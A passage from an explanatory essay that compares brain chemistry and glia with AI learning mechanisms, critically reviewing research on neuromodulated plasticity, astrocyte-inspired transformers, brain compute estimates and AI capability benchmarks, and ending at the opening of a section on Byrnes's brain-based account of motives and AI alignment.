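The plastic part starts at zero in each new task and stays between −1 and 1, and $\alpha_{ij}$ scales its effect. The outputs of the sending and receiving units are $x_i$ and $x_j$. The network itself computes the signal $M$, which plays the role of dopamine. If the two outputs are 0.8 and 0.5 and $M$ is 0.5, the plastic part rises by 0.2. If $M$ is zero, the plastic part doesn't change, however active the units are. Gradient descent sets $w$, $\alpha$ and the weights that produce $M$ by training the network on many tasks, so the network learns when to change its connections. A second version adds an eligibility trace, as in the three-factor rules for real synapses.

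In one test, a network with 200 recurrent units had to use rewards to learn which of four random patterns was the target. It had about 15 trials before the patterns changed. Networks with the signal $M$ learned to do this task, while networks with uncontrolled plasticity or no plasticity failed. The signal also helped networks find a reward in a small maze.

The gains were much smaller in language. Miconi and colleagues trained LSTMs, the leading language networks before transformers, to predict the next word in a collection of about a million words. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. With 4.8 million parameters (adjustable numbers), an ordinary LSTM scored 104.3. Plasticity alone lowered this to 103.8, and adding $M$ lowered it to 102.7. The eligibility trace lowered it to 102.5, but that last improvement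 could have been due to chance.

The comparison was fair because all four versions had the same number of parameters and the researchers tuned each with equal effort. In the larger model, which had 24.2 million parameters, $M$ and plasticity together lowered perplexity from 62.5 to 61.4. This was a 1.7% improvement, similar to the 1.5% in a model one-fifth the size. However, the larger baseline lacked one of the original model's protections against overfitting, and both models are very small by current standards.

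The signal $M$ is a gate, a learned number that multiplies another quantity. LSTMs already use gates to control their memory, and transformers form temporary associations between words through attention, without changing any weights. The experiments are good evidence that a network can benefit from controlling its own plasticity, but not that the controlling signal has to resemble dopamine.

### A gate against forgetting

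Networks that learn one task after another tend to lose the earlier ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Beaulieu, Frati and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Continually Learn*, tried to prevent this with a second network that gates the first. Their system, ANML, works as follows:

1. Both networks receive the same image. The first extracts features from it, and the second produces a number between 0 and 1 for each feature.
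2. The system multiplies each feature by its number. A feature of 2 with a gate of 0.05 becomes 0.1.
3. The last layer classifies the image from the gated features. For a given error, a weight changes in proportion to its input, so a gate of 0.05 also cuts the change in that weight to a twentieth.
4. Before the real test, the system practises learning. It studies 20 images of one handwritten character, then takes a test on that character and a random sample of others. Gradient descent adjusts both networks so that the next round of practice causes less forgetting.

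After 20,000 rounds of practice, ANML learned 600 new characters in sequence, from 15 images of each. It then recognised 63.8% of images it had not seen before. The best earlier method, OML, scored 18.2%, or 44.2% when only its last layer could change. All the systems had about 6 million parameters. ANML scored 71% when it was trained on the same images in mixed order, so learning the characters in sequence lowered its accuracy by only about 7 percentage points.

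These figures don't isolate the effect of the gate, because OML also differed from ANML in its layers and in which of them changed during practice. Frati, Traft and colleagues (2023) tested the gate separately in *Reset It and Forget It*. Three of the four authors had also worked on ANML. When they removed the gating network, accuracy was 67%, the same as in their rebuilt version of ANML.

Most of the benefit came from resetting the last-layer weights for a character to random values just before the system practises it, a step that earlier researchers had treated as a detail. Without these resets, accuracy fell to about 42%. Frati and colleagues suggest that repeated resets push the earlier layers toward features that a fresh last layer can quickly learn to use. They also tested a simpler procedure, which alternates between studying one character and reviewing a mixed batch. Combined with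 resets, it often matched the elaborate practice procedure with much less computation. ANML does resist forgetting, but its imitation of neuromodulation contributes little to that resistance.

### Passing credit between neurons

Other researchers use neuromodulators to replace part of backpropagation. Suppose neuron A excites B, B excites C, and only C connects to the output. If the output is wrong, all three contributed to the error. Backpropagation calculates each neuron's contribution by tracing the error back through the exact connections, which real neurons probably can't do. A three-factor rule called e-prop avoids this by sending the error only to neurons that connect directly to the output, so in its basic form only C receives a correction.

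Liu, Smith and colleagues (2020; final version 2021) proposed in *A solution to temporal credit assignment using cell-type-specific modulatory signals* that diffusing neuropeptides carry some of the missing credit. In this example, C would release a modulator according to its contribution to the error. The modulator's effect on B would depend on the types of the two neurons, and B would need no information about the exact strength of its connection to C. The model had six types of neuron and modulator, according to the Allen Institute's *Hundreds of small molecules known as neuromodulators might influence how we learn*.

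This rule passes credit back across only one connection, so it reaches B but not A. *Biologically-plausible backpropagation through arbitrary timespans via local neuromodulators* (Liu, Smith and colleagues, 2022) extended it to any number of connections with a rule called ModProp. ModProp replaces individual connection strengths with averages for each pair of neuron types, and each neuron's changing responsiveness with a constant. It did better than the earlier biological rules on several tasks that require memory.

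ModProp also takes less computation than the standard exact method for learning in real time. With 100 neurons and credit passed back 10 steps, it needs on the order of $10 \times 100^2$, or 100,000, operations at each moment, while the exact method needs on the order of $100^4$, or 100 million. However, engineers rarely use the exact method. They normally use backpropagation through time, which also takes far less computation than the exact method but has to store the network's history and work backward through it. ModProp's practical advantage is that it can learn as events happen, which matters more for a robot or a specialised chip than for training a chatbot.

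In both of these rules, credit still travels along the network's connections. Barretto-Bittar, Levina and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion of neuromodulators for temporal credit assignment*, let it spread through space instead. They placed simulated spiking neurons on a grid and kept only 10% of the possible feedback connections, so most neurons received no error signal directly. At each time step, a quarter of the signal at each neuron disappeared and the rest spread evenly over that neuron and its eight neighbours, so a signal of 1 became about 0.083 at each of the nine positions. Each synapse then changed according to the local signal and its own eligibility trace.

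The researchers compared this method with e-prop on three tasks, training 20 networks for each. The networks had to reproduce a wave, judge whether two cues separated by a delay were the same, or report which side had shown more cues. Diffusion improved learning on all three tasks, but backpropagation through time still worked better.

Two control experiments limit what can be concluded from this about chemistry. When the researchers restored the missing feedback connections, diffusion no longer gave a clear advantage. They also shuffled the neurons' positions on the diffusion grid, so that the signal spread to random neurons instead of nearby ones. The networks learned about as well as they had without shuffling, although in two tasks the weight changes pointed slightly further from those of backpropagation. Diffusion evidently helps because it brings some error signal to neurons that would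 otherwise get none, and it hardly matters which neurons share it. A real brain may need this because its feedback is sparse, but a computer can send every unit its own error.

*Cholinergic modulation enables scalable action selection learning in a computational model* (2025) describes a model of the striatum in which acetylcholine makes learning from dopamine more selective. Each channel in the model controls one action. Dopamine reaches every channel, but a brief pause in acetylcholine limits learning to the one that has just acted. The model learned better than the team's earlier version without acetylcholine, in which competing signals interfered with each other. Standard reinforcement learning programs already achieve this selectivity by recording which action they took and updating only that action's value.

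### Transformers with astrocyte-like attention

Researchers have also trained systems based on the theory that astrocytes could help compute attention. An ordinary transformer compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the work. Linear attention, an existing engineering method, adds up the products of keys and values once and reuses the total for every query, so doubling the text only doubles the work.

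Mia, Bal and Sengupta (2023) made two main additions to linear attention in *Delving Deeper Into Astromorphic Transformers*. The first was information about the distance between tokens, which they attribute to slow astrocyte signals. The second was based on simulations in which an astrocyte's calcium rises less and less steeply as its input increases. To imitate this, they raised the total used in attention's division step to the power of 0.25. The table compares their system with an ordinary transformer and with linear attention without the additions.

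| Task | Ordinary transformer | Linear attention | Astromorphic transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews (accuracy) | 88.9% | 88.4% | 88.7% |
| Classifying small images (accuracy) | 97.4% | 96.8% | 97.0% |
| Predicting text (perplexity, lower is better) | 73.4 | 123.3, training failed | 33.8 |

On the first two tasks, the astromorphic transformer recovered part of the small drop in performance caused by switching to linear attention, but the differences are close to the margins of error. It did not beat the ordinary transformer on either task.

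The text result is far better, but it needs replication. In the paper's equations, all the contributions to attention come from the whole sequence. A model predicting the next word must not have access to later words, so a replication should first check that no information from them leaked through. The system also had only one layer, and an ordinary one-layer transformer is a weak baseline for language.

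The additions made training faster. On the film reviews, the full system reached 85% accuracy after 16 passes through the data. It took 22 passes without the distance information and 54 without either addition. On the images, the corresponding figures were 45, 111 and 215 passes.

But neither addition is specific to astrocytes. Mia and colleagues took the distance information from methods already used in image transformers. The power of 0.25 also changes the scale of the output. If the total is 625, its fourth root is 5, so dividing by the root instead of the total makes the result 125 times larger. A larger output from attention might speed up training by itself. Comparing the system with one that multiplies attention by a well-chosen constant would test this.

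### A memory for long sequences

Mia, Bal and Sengupta (2026), in *RMAAT*, added a slower memory to this design. Their system has four steps:

1. It divides a long sequence into segments of up to 1,024 tokens.
2. It processes each segment with astromorphic attention, together with 4 to 32 extra memory tokens that carry information from earlier segments.
3. It multiplies the updated memory tokens by a retention factor before passing them on. The factors come from a simulated astrocyte process that gradually saturates. They shrink from one segment to the next and add up to 1, so with eight segments they average 0.125.
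4. During training, it stores only the memory tokens between segments. When it needs the details of a segment to calculate gradients, it processes that segment again.

Mia and colleagues tested RMAAT on five tasks from Long Range Arena, a benchmark for long sequences. The tasks include matching documents and recognising images presented one pixel at a time. RMAAT averaged 68.0%, compared with 54.4% for an ordinary transformer and 63.6% for the Recurrent Memory Transformer (RMT), which also passes memory tokens between segments. RMAAT used 3.4 to 5.3 gigabytes of memory, while RMT used 12.7 to 24. It trained up to 1.73 times as fast as RMT, but slightly slower on one task.

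The comparison leaves out stronger baselines from a class called state-space models, which process sequences through a continuously updated internal state. One of them, S4, had averaged roughly 80% on the same five tasks years earlier, so RMAAT is not among the best systems for long sequences, even on this benchmark. Mia and colleagues explain that they wanted to compare RMAAT with other efficient transformers, which is reasonable for studying their design.

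The ablations help separate the gain in accuracy from the saving in memory. The table gives results for document matching, the task with the longest sequences.

| System | Accuracy | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| RMT | 79.3% | 18.3 GB |
| Linear attention with memory tokens | 78.4% | 12.1 GB |
| The same, with the retention factor and RMAAT's training method | 79.2% | 3.4 GB |
| RMAAT without the retention factor | 80.5% | 3.4 GB |
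| RMAAT with standard training | Similar to full RMAAT | 15.0 GB |
| Full RMAAT | 83.2% | 3.4 GB |

Nearly all of the memory saving comes from the training method, Astrocytic Memory Replay Backpropagation, which works just as well with ordinary linear attention. The method closely resembles gradient checkpointing, a common technique in which a program stores a few intermediate results and recalculates the rest. Despite its name, astrocytes aren't needed to explain why it works.

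The astrocyte-inspired parts improve accuracy more. Removing the retention factor lowered accuracy by 2.7 percentage points here and by 1 point on a text classification task. Replacing astromorphic attention with ordinary linear attention lowered it by 4 points. However, the paper does not compare the retention factor with a learned one or a simple fixed decay, either of which might work just as well. LSTMs have long used learned gates to control how much memory they keep.

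RMAAT's factors also depend on the total number of segments, so the system has to know the length of a sequence in advance. A chatbot, for example, doesn't know how long a conversation will last. RMAAT had only one layer in four of the tasks and three in the other, so the results can't show whether its advantages would hold in a large model. Lower memory use and faster training could save energy, but the researchers did not measure energy use directly.

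### Training by trial and error

Backpropagation is hard to build into some kinds of specialised hardware, because the error has to travel backward through every connection. *Multiplexed gradient descent* (McCaughan, Oripov and colleagues, 2023) describes an alternative in which the hardware makes a tiny random change to every weight at once, measures how the total error changes, and broadcasts that single number to all the weights. At each weight, the hardware combines the number with that weight's own recent change to estimate how steeply the error rises or falls as the weight changes.

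The two-weight unit from the first section shows why this is slow. Its true slopes were −0.6 and −0.3. If the first weight rises by 0.01 and the second falls by the same amount, the error changes by about $-0.006 + 0.003 = -0.003$. Dividing by each weight's own change gives slope estimates of −0.3 and +0.3, and the second has the wrong sign. If both weights rise by 0.01, both estimates are −0.9. Averaging the two trials gives the correct slopes. With thousands of weights, the estimates are much noisier and the hardware needs many more trials.

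*Astrocyte Biocomputing* (O'Neill, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called δ-MGD for choosing better changes. A small helper network stands in for the astrocytes. It receives the correct label for each example and estimates one number for each neuron, representing the direction in which that neuron's activity should move. The change to a synapse is the receiving neuron's number multiplied by the sending neuron's activity. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons has a million weights, but the helper only has to estimate 1,000 numbers. The measured change in error then shows whether the estimates were good.

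The team tested a variant of this method on a network with 550,000 parameters that classified small colour images. The variant came close to the accuracy of ordinary gradient descent, and it reached a given accuracy sooner when the team updated the helper's guesses more often. This supports the idea that well-chosen changes speed up trial-and-error training.

But in this test the researchers used backpropagation to produce the helper's guesses, so the experiment shows how useful good guesses would be, not that a system can find them without backpropagation. The guesses made training faster than random changes did, but they did not make the network more accurate than one trained normally. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that the speedup varies with the problem and the network's design.

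It is also unclear whether real astrocytes could do this job. The helper has to push different synapses in different directions depending on the current example, and O'Neill and colleagues say it is an open question whether a single astrocyte can do this. The helper itself is an ordinary network that groups weights by the neuron they lead to, and an engineer could have designed it without knowing about astrocytes.

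The same paper reviews a second method, rhythmic sharing, in which connections strengthen and weaken in slow cycles inspired by rhythms in astrocytes. When the kind of input changes, the timing of the cycles shifts and a different group of connections works together. In Kang and Losert's tests, this let a network learn a new pattern without losing an old one. They compared it with a basic echo state network, a type of network whose internal connections stay fixed, so the tests don't show how it compares with methods that are better at preventing forgetting.

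Rhythmic sharing can also help detect faults in machinery. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the fraction of faults a detector finds with the fraction of its alarms that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

| Data | Best detector without rhythmic sharing | Best detector with it | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated jet engines | 0.676 | 0.831 | 0.956 |
| Water treatment plant | 0.792 | 0.871 | 0.811 |
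| Water distribution system | 0.318 | 0.694 | 0.377 |

The method improved scores on all three datasets, with a large gain on the hardest, and set records on two. These results are the paper's best evidence of a practical benefit. Testing the method with an ordinary slow memory in place of the cycles would show whether the rhythm itself is responsible for the gains.

O'Neill and colleagues go further and call astrocyte-like processing a "necessary" layer that current networks omit. But in their own image test, the network trained by ordinary gradient descent did at least as well without one. Some authors may also have a financial interest in the methods, because the paper discloses a pending patent application and Wolfgang Losert, a senior author, founded a company called Astrocomputing.AI.

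## Can AI match human abilities without these features?

The networks in the last section were small, so their results can't show whether the lack of chemical signalling or glia holds back the largest AI systems. Estimates of how much computing these parts of the brain do can help answer that question, as can the performance of AI systems without them on many kinds of human work.

### How much computing does a brain do?

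In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) estimated how fast a computer would have to be to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. The estimate counts basic arithmetic operations, such as one addition or multiplication. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy.

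The main calculation multiplies the number of synapses by how often a pulse reaches each one and by the operations needed to model each arrival:

$$(10^{14}\text{ to }10^{15}) \times (0.1\text{ to }1\text{ per second}) \times (1\text{ to }100) = 10^{13}\text{ to }10^{17}\text{ operations per second}$$

Simulating a pulse at a synapse takes one operation if the pulse simply adds the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. A hundred operations allow for details such as how the voltage rises and falls over time. Calculating when each neuron fires takes a similar amount of computation. Simulating 100 billion neurons takes $10^{13}$ operations per second with the simplest artificial unit, updated 100 times a second, and about $10^{17}$ with a standard model of the membrane's ion channels.

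The computation needed for learning probably falls in the same range. A Hebbian rule takes perhaps three to five operations per update. Gradient descent roughly doubles the computation needed to run a network, because the backward pass takes about as much as the forward pass. Carlsmith considers learning one of the largest uncertainties, since nobody knows which rule the brain uses.

Carlsmith concludes that $10^{15}$ operations per second is more likely than not to be enough to match the human brain's performance on tasks, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than $10^{21}$ is needed. In 2020, a $10,000 chip could already perform about $10^{14}$. But these figures are for running a finished system, and training one takes far more computation. An image recogniser that Carlsmith cites uses about $10^{10}$ operations to classify a picture, and training it took a billion times as many.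 The estimate also applies only to performing tasks, and copying a particular person's brain could require more detail.

### Would chemistry and glia add much?

Carlsmith thinks other signals would add little to this total, because most are slower, less precisely aimed or less frequent than signals at fast synapses. For example, he cites research suggesting that a neuron may need several hundred action potentials to release one packet of neuropeptide, and that cells secreting oxytocin release about one packet every few seconds.

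Suppose a neuron with 7,000 synapses fires once a second and releases a packet of peptide every four seconds. It sends 28,000 pulses through its synapses for each packet it releases. If modelling a pulse takes one operation, modelling a packet would have to take 28,000 operations to match the computation needed for the synapses.

Carlsmith notes that the brain has roughly as many glia as neurons. If each glial cell did as much computing as a neuron, including glia would double the estimate of the brain's total computation. By one estimate, though, a non-neuronal cell uses about 3% as much energy as a neuron, so if computing were proportional to energy use, glia would add about 3%. Either increase is small compared with the uncertainty in Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computation, whose upper end is 10,000 times its lower end.

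*Glial Signaling*, an earlier analysis by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, likewise concludes that glia might add "a small factor". It cites an experiment in which waves of calcium crossed the glia of a rat's retina at 14 micrometres per second. At that speed, a wave takes more than a minute to travel a millimetre. Action potentials travel about a million times faster. But some glial signals are faster than these waves. Carlsmith cites astrocytes that responded about 120 milliseconds after nearby neurons did, and others that detected activity at a single synapse.

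The 3% figure may be too low. *Astrocytic and neuronal accumulation of elevated extracellular K+* reviews imaging studies in which glia, almost certainly astrocytes, accounted for 20 to 25% of the cortex's oxygen-based energy use. *Metabolic interactions in the brain* attributes 5 to 15% of the whole brain's energy use to astrocytes. Direct measurements are scarce. *ATP Metabolism of Astrocytes* gives a figure for resting astrocytes in a dish but reports no known figure for astrocytes in a living brain.

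It is also hard to divide the brain's energy use between neurons and glia. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* explains that astrocytes take up most of the brain's glucose but pass much of its energy on to neurons as lactate. Still, the exact split hardly affects the conclusion. If glia used 25% of the energy and neurons 75%, glia would add a third to Carlsmith's total.

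The weaker step is the assumption that cells using little energy do little computing. Laughlin, in *Neuromorphic computers, brains and development*, argues that proteins compute using very little energy. When one molecule binds to a protein, the protein can change shape and so respond differently to another molecule, which lets groups of proteins combine signals and store the results. Laughlin puts their energy use within a factor of 50 of the physical minimum. *Principles of Neural Design* (Sterling and Laughlin, 2015) lists "compute with chemistry" as its first principle. If proteins are this efficient, glia could do a good deal of computing with little energy.

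AI Impacts anticipates this objection, arguing that if glia could do the same computing as neurons for much less energy, they should take up most of the brain, which they don't. But this assumes that the two kinds of cell could do the same jobs, and a slow cell can't replace a fast one in catching a ball, however little energy it uses. The energy figures are therefore good evidence that glia don't do most of the brain's fast computing, but weak evidence about how much slow computing they do.

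### Slow signals can be complicated, and cheap ones essential

Simulating a slow process can require frequent calculations. Eve Marder, who studies crabs and lobsters, told Carlsmith that neuroscientists separate fast and slow processes partly because of the limits of their experiments and computers. In the brain, the two interact. For example, an eligibility trace may last for seconds, but a simulation has to update it whenever its synapse is active.

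A slow signal could still take a lot of computing to model if its effects are complicated. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone, 2019-2020*, Marblestone, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, raises this concern about the cortex's many neuropeptides, which might interact in a great many ways. In the example above, if one packet of peptide reached 1,000 cells, 28 operations per cell would be enough to match the computing needed for the synapses. Marblestone nonetheless expects better knowledge of the brain's chemistry to leave estimates of its computing power within the same order of magnitude or so, and sees no evidence that glia would change them greatly.

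Each astrocyte touches many synapses, so astrocytes might add more than expected from their number. Carlsmith cites an estimate of two million synapses for a human astrocyte, but that can't be the average if each synapse has only one astrocyte branch beside it. If a fifth of the brain's 85 billion non-neuronal cells are astrocytes and each touches two million synapses, the total would be $3.4 \times 10^{16}$, at least 34 times the number of synapses in the brain.

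Counting by synapse avoids this problem. If every synapse has one astrocyte branch, and a simulation updates each branch once a second using ten operations, simulating the astrocytes would take $10^{15}$ to $10^{16}$ operations per second. That is much more than the 3% suggested by their energy use. It could be more than a simple model of the neurons would need, but it is still within Carlsmith's range.

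The total would far exceed the range only if the branches did something much more elaborate. In the model that gives one astrocyte an enormous memory, for instance, each of a million branches has a separate link to every other branch. Updating all those links once a second throughout the brain would take about $10^{22}$ operations, but nobody has found such links in real astrocytes.

Neurons themselves may be a bigger source of error in the estimate. Beniaguev and colleagues used a seven-layer artificial network to imitate a detailed computer model of a single cortical neuron. Carlsmith calculated that running one of these networks for every neuron in the brain would take about $10^{21}$ operations per second. But the brain's abilities may not depend on so much detail, and a smaller network might have been enough to imitate the model.

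The most important reply to Carlsmith's argument is that a signal can take little computation and still be essential. In the three-factor rule, one number, $M$, can control learning at thousands of synapses. $M$ takes almost no work to calculate, but if it is always zero, the synapses never change. The learning rate plays a similar role in gradient descent, since a network can't learn if the rate is zero.

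Carlsmith accepts this, and asks only whether the other signals would greatly increase the computation needed to imitate the brain. Newer experiments on astrocytes fit this distinction between a signal's importance and the computation it requires. Zebrafish need their astrocytes to give up swimming, but the running total of recent failures that these cells keep is easy to compute. That makes such features easier to add to a machine, but doesn't show whether the machine needs them.

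### What AI systems have instead

A machine may already have something that does the same job. The table lists the closest functional counterparts.

| In the brain | Counterpart in AI | What they have in common | Where the likeness breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dopamine's reward signals | Prediction errors in reinforcement learning | Better-than-expected results strengthen the choices that led to them | Dopamine also responds to neutral cues and to actions; programs usually use one precisely defined reward |
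| Neuromodulators that change how fast an animal learns | Adaptive learning rates | Both change the size of each learning step | The program adjusts steps using past slopes, with no sense of danger, hunger or surprise |
| Chemicals that switch circuits between modes | Gates | Both multiply or block signals without changing the underlying connections | A gate usually acts at once on one stream of numbers; a chemical can alter many cells for minutes and change what they learn |
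| Astrocytes that might favour some inputs over others | Attention | Both would make the response to one input depend on many others | Attention is exact and fast; its link to astrocytes is only a theory |
| Lasting internal states, such as arousal or a record of failures | Context, the text a model can currently use | Recent events change behaviour without changing the weights | Context records events in words or images, and its effect ends when the text is removed |

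Adam, a popular form of gradient descent, gives each weight an adaptive learning rate by dividing the weight's recent average slope by the slope's recent typical size. If two weights have steady slopes of 0.6 and 0.006, ordinary gradient descent moves the first 100 times as far as the second, but Adam moves both by about the same amount. This helps when some weights have much smaller slopes than others. A brain's learning rate can also depend on what is happening to the animal, and Adam has no direct equivalent of that.

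Context is probably the most useful counterpart to these features in today's chatbots. An AI agent that reads a log of its failed attempts can try something else, much as astrocytes help a zebrafish stop a futile struggle. But the log changes the agent's behaviour only if the model learned during training that repeated failure is a reason to stop, whereas the fish has a circuit that makes it stop.

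Brains also combine jobs that AI systems keep separate. Noradrenaline can change both how a circuit responds now and which of its synapses strengthen later. In a standard AI system, gates and attention affect the current response, while the learning rate matters only during training. Separate controls are easier for engineers to adjust, but once training ends, the model has no mechanism for changing its weights in response to an important event.

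### What current systems can do

In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Companies don't publish every detail of their models, but there is no sign that the leading ones simulate astrocytes or diffusing chemicals. Solving mathematical problems at this level therefore doesn't seem to require either.

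Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) introduced a broader test, the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents complete freelance projects. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the 240 projects came from 358 freelancers and were worth $144,000 in total. Human judges compare the AI's work with a professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good.

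| Date | Best system | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | The best agent at launch | 2.5% |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

The last two figures come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some of the improvement may have come from better scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and manages its work.

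In October 2025, agents failed 97.5% of the projects. By July 2026, a system with no known equivalent of an astrocyte completed roughly six times as many projects to a professional standard as those agents had, so the extra projects didn't require simulated glia. The projects it failed might have needed something that its design lacked, but blaming the 2025 failures on a lack of neuromodulators or glia would have been wrong for many of those projects.

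An AI model can score highly on capability tests and still fall short of a good employee. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the organisation's standard for its own staff, not even the two that scored highest on its index of AI capabilities.

### Learning from less data

AI systems usually need much more data than people do. AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing about 4.9 million games against itself, according to Carlsmith. Somebody who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the program became stronger than any human player. But people still understand some things better than language models do, even though the models train on trillions of words and most people have heard or read far fewer than a billion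 by adulthood.

Brain chemistry could explain part of this gap. A single plateau potential can create a place cell, and neuromodulators can make an animal learn more from an important event than from an ordinary one. Standard training changes a model's weights in many small steps.

But a chemical that broadcasts one signal to many synapses doesn't by itself make learning efficient. Trial-and-error training, which relies on such a signal, needs more data than gradient descent, and Carlsmith notes that the disadvantage grows with the size of the network. Blake Richards, a neuroscientist Carlsmith consulted, thinks people learn from too little data to be using such a method. If he's right, the brain must have a more precise way of assigning credit, and its broadcast signals can't fully explain its efficiency.

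There are other good explanations for the gap. Evolution has given newborn brains useful structure, so a child doesn't start from random connections. Children also handle objects, ask questions and choose what to look at, while a language model mostly trains on text that somebody else selected. A chatbot can often use a new word correctly after seeing one example in its context, though, so it doesn't always need much data to learn something temporarily.

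To link the gap to chemical signalling, researchers would have to add a modulatory signal to an otherwise identical network and show that the modified network reaches the same performance with much less data. In the small language networks that controlled their own plasticity, the gain was less than 2%.

### Learning after training

People keep learning throughout their lives, whereas a chatbot's weights normally stay fixed after release. The chatbot can use new information in its context, and an agent can save notes for later, but neither changes the weights. A person who practises a skill gets better at it without having to reread notes.

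Companies partly choose to keep a model's weights fixed after release. They can test one version and then let millions of people use it. If every conversation changed the weights, the company would have to keep testing the model, and one user could affect what it did for others. Catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier when it is trained on something new, is also a technical obstacle.

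This gap has the best case for a link to chemistry inside cells. In Benna and Fusi's model, hidden variables that change at different speeds let a synapse learn quickly without quickly forgetting. Carlsmith cites Kaplanis and colleagues (2018), who gave artificial learners connections of this kind. Each connection had 30 extra variables, but the program took only 1.5 to 2 times as long to run. Carlsmith thinks arguments that a more complex synapse solves a real problem, such as forgetting, could justify a higher estimate of the brain's computing.

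Even so, the useful part is the set of timescales, which ordinary numbers in a computer can provide. Other remedies for forgetting, such as training on a mixture of old and new examples, have no obvious connection to chemistry. Marblestone suggested to Open Philanthropy that the brain may have so many neurons because learning continuously is so hard. If so, a network might need more units rather than more complicated ones.

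### Working consistently

Small errors matter more in long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and can't correct its mistakes, it completes a 50-step project without error only 36% of the time. At 99.5% per step, it succeeds 78% of the time. A model can therefore do very well on short test questions and still be unreliable at work. This may help explain why the models with the highest scores failed Epoch AI's test.

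Neuromodulators help animals stay alert, persist with a task, and stop when it isn't working. An AI agent that repeats a failed approach might benefit from a similar control, but its developers could add one without imitating brain chemistry. For example, the program could count failures and make the agent change its plan after three. Agents can also improve by checking their work more often or by training on longer tasks.

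Brain chemistry may not make people more consistent overall, because the signals that help someone concentrate also vary with sleep, hunger and stress. No experiment has yet linked the inconsistency of large AI models to their lack of neuromodulators or glia.

### Using less energy

The brain runs on about 20 watts. A modern AI chip draws roughly 1,000 watts and performs about $10^{15}$ operations per second, so it gets about $10^{12}$ operations from each joule of energy. How the brain compares depends on which of Carlsmith's figures is right:

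| Computing needed to match the brain | Operations per joule at 20 watts | Compared with the chip |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{13}$ per second | $5 \times 10^{11}$ | Half as efficient |
| $10^{15}$ per second | $5 \times 10^{13}$ | 50 times as efficient |
| $10^{17}$ per second | $5 \times 10^{15}$ | 5,000 times as efficient |

Laughlin links the brain's efficiency to chemistry. Neuromorphic chips copy some features of the brain and use less energy than ordinary processors. Laughlin argues that they remain limited because solid-state electronics are less efficient and flexible than proteins, which can also repair and rebuild the circuits they form.

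Other features of the brain save energy too. An ordinary computer uses much of its energy moving data between its memory and its processor, while the brain stores and processes information in the same place. The forum post *Brain Efficiency* estimates that the brain's long-distance wiring could work on as little as 0.1 to 1 watt, partly because each axon carries only about ten bits a second. Working slowly also saves energy, and Laughlin (2013) points out in *The influence of metabolic energy on neural computation* that an efficient brain works only as fast and as accurately as its tasks require.

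Chemistry probably does contribute to the energy gap, then, because the brain's hardware is itself chemical. Proteins save energy in ordinary fast synapses as well as in the slower processes that artificial networks leave out. Simulating a neuromodulator or an astrocyte on a digital chip doesn't bring these savings. It adds operations, so it uses more energy unless it lets the network do the same work with fewer operations elsewhere.

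## What do the omissions mean for AI alignment?

AI alignment aims to get AI systems to pursue what people intend, so it depends on a system's motives as well as its abilities. A system can match people at a task without sharing their reasons for doing it. Dopamine and other neuromodulators help form an animal's motives. A network that leaves out these chemicals might therefore learn as well as a person but end up with very different goals.

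### A learner with a built-in teacher

Steven Byrnes, a former physicist who works on AI safety, has developed this idea in detail. Byrnes (revised 2026), in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, divides the brain in two. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, and makes up more than 90% of the brain. Early in life its output is useless, like that of an artificial network with random weights, but improves with experience. The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes largely specify its circuits, which run reflexes and send signals that determine what the learning subsystem learns.

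Some of these signals are rewards. Byrnes calls their built-in causes innate drives, such as the drives to eat when hungry and to avoid pain. A squirrel and a person may have similar learning algorithms, but the squirrel's brainstem might reward burying nuts while the person's rewards social status. Similarly, the same program can learn chess or Go, depending on which game it is rewarded for.

The steering subsystem has simple senses of its own. A visual area in the brainstem, the superior colliculus, can respond to a face or a fast-growing dark shape without the cortex. But no fixed circuit can recognise debt or a job interview, which people have to learn about. Byrnes proposes that the learning subsystem links such ideas to innate reactions through predictors he calls Thought Assessors. Each learns to predict a particular steering signal from whatever the cortex is representing. A predictor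 trained on a person's reactions to real spiders can later respond to the word "spider" and set off the same reaction.

Neuromodulators probably carry some of the steering signals. Byrnes suggests that dopamine trains many of the predictors, that acetylcholine may help control attention and learning rates, and that the locus coeruleus, the main source of noradrenaline, controls arousal. Glia have no particular role in his account.

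### From a friend's smile to a motive

*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024) uses these parts to explain why people want others to like them. Suppose Mia shows her friend Tom a drawing, and he looks up at her and smiles.

1. Detectors in Mia's brainstem respond to a face turned toward her, and switch on a signal that another person is present.
2. This signal draws Mia's attention to Tom and, for a fraction of a second, away from the sensations of her own body.
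3. Mia's cortex represents how Tom seems to feel. A predictor that learned from Mia's own pleasure responds to his.
4. The steering subsystem combines the two signals, a person and pleasure, and produces a reward.
5. The reward strengthens the thoughts and actions that led to it. Tom was looking at Mia, so he was probably thinking about her, and she learns to want his approval.
6. Other predictors learn to anticipate the reward. Imagining Tom's approval becomes rewarding too, so Mia may take care over a drawing that nobody will see.

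In Byrnes's proposal, the reward also depends on whether Mia regards Tom as a friend and on how important the encounter feels. The simplest equation that fits this description is:

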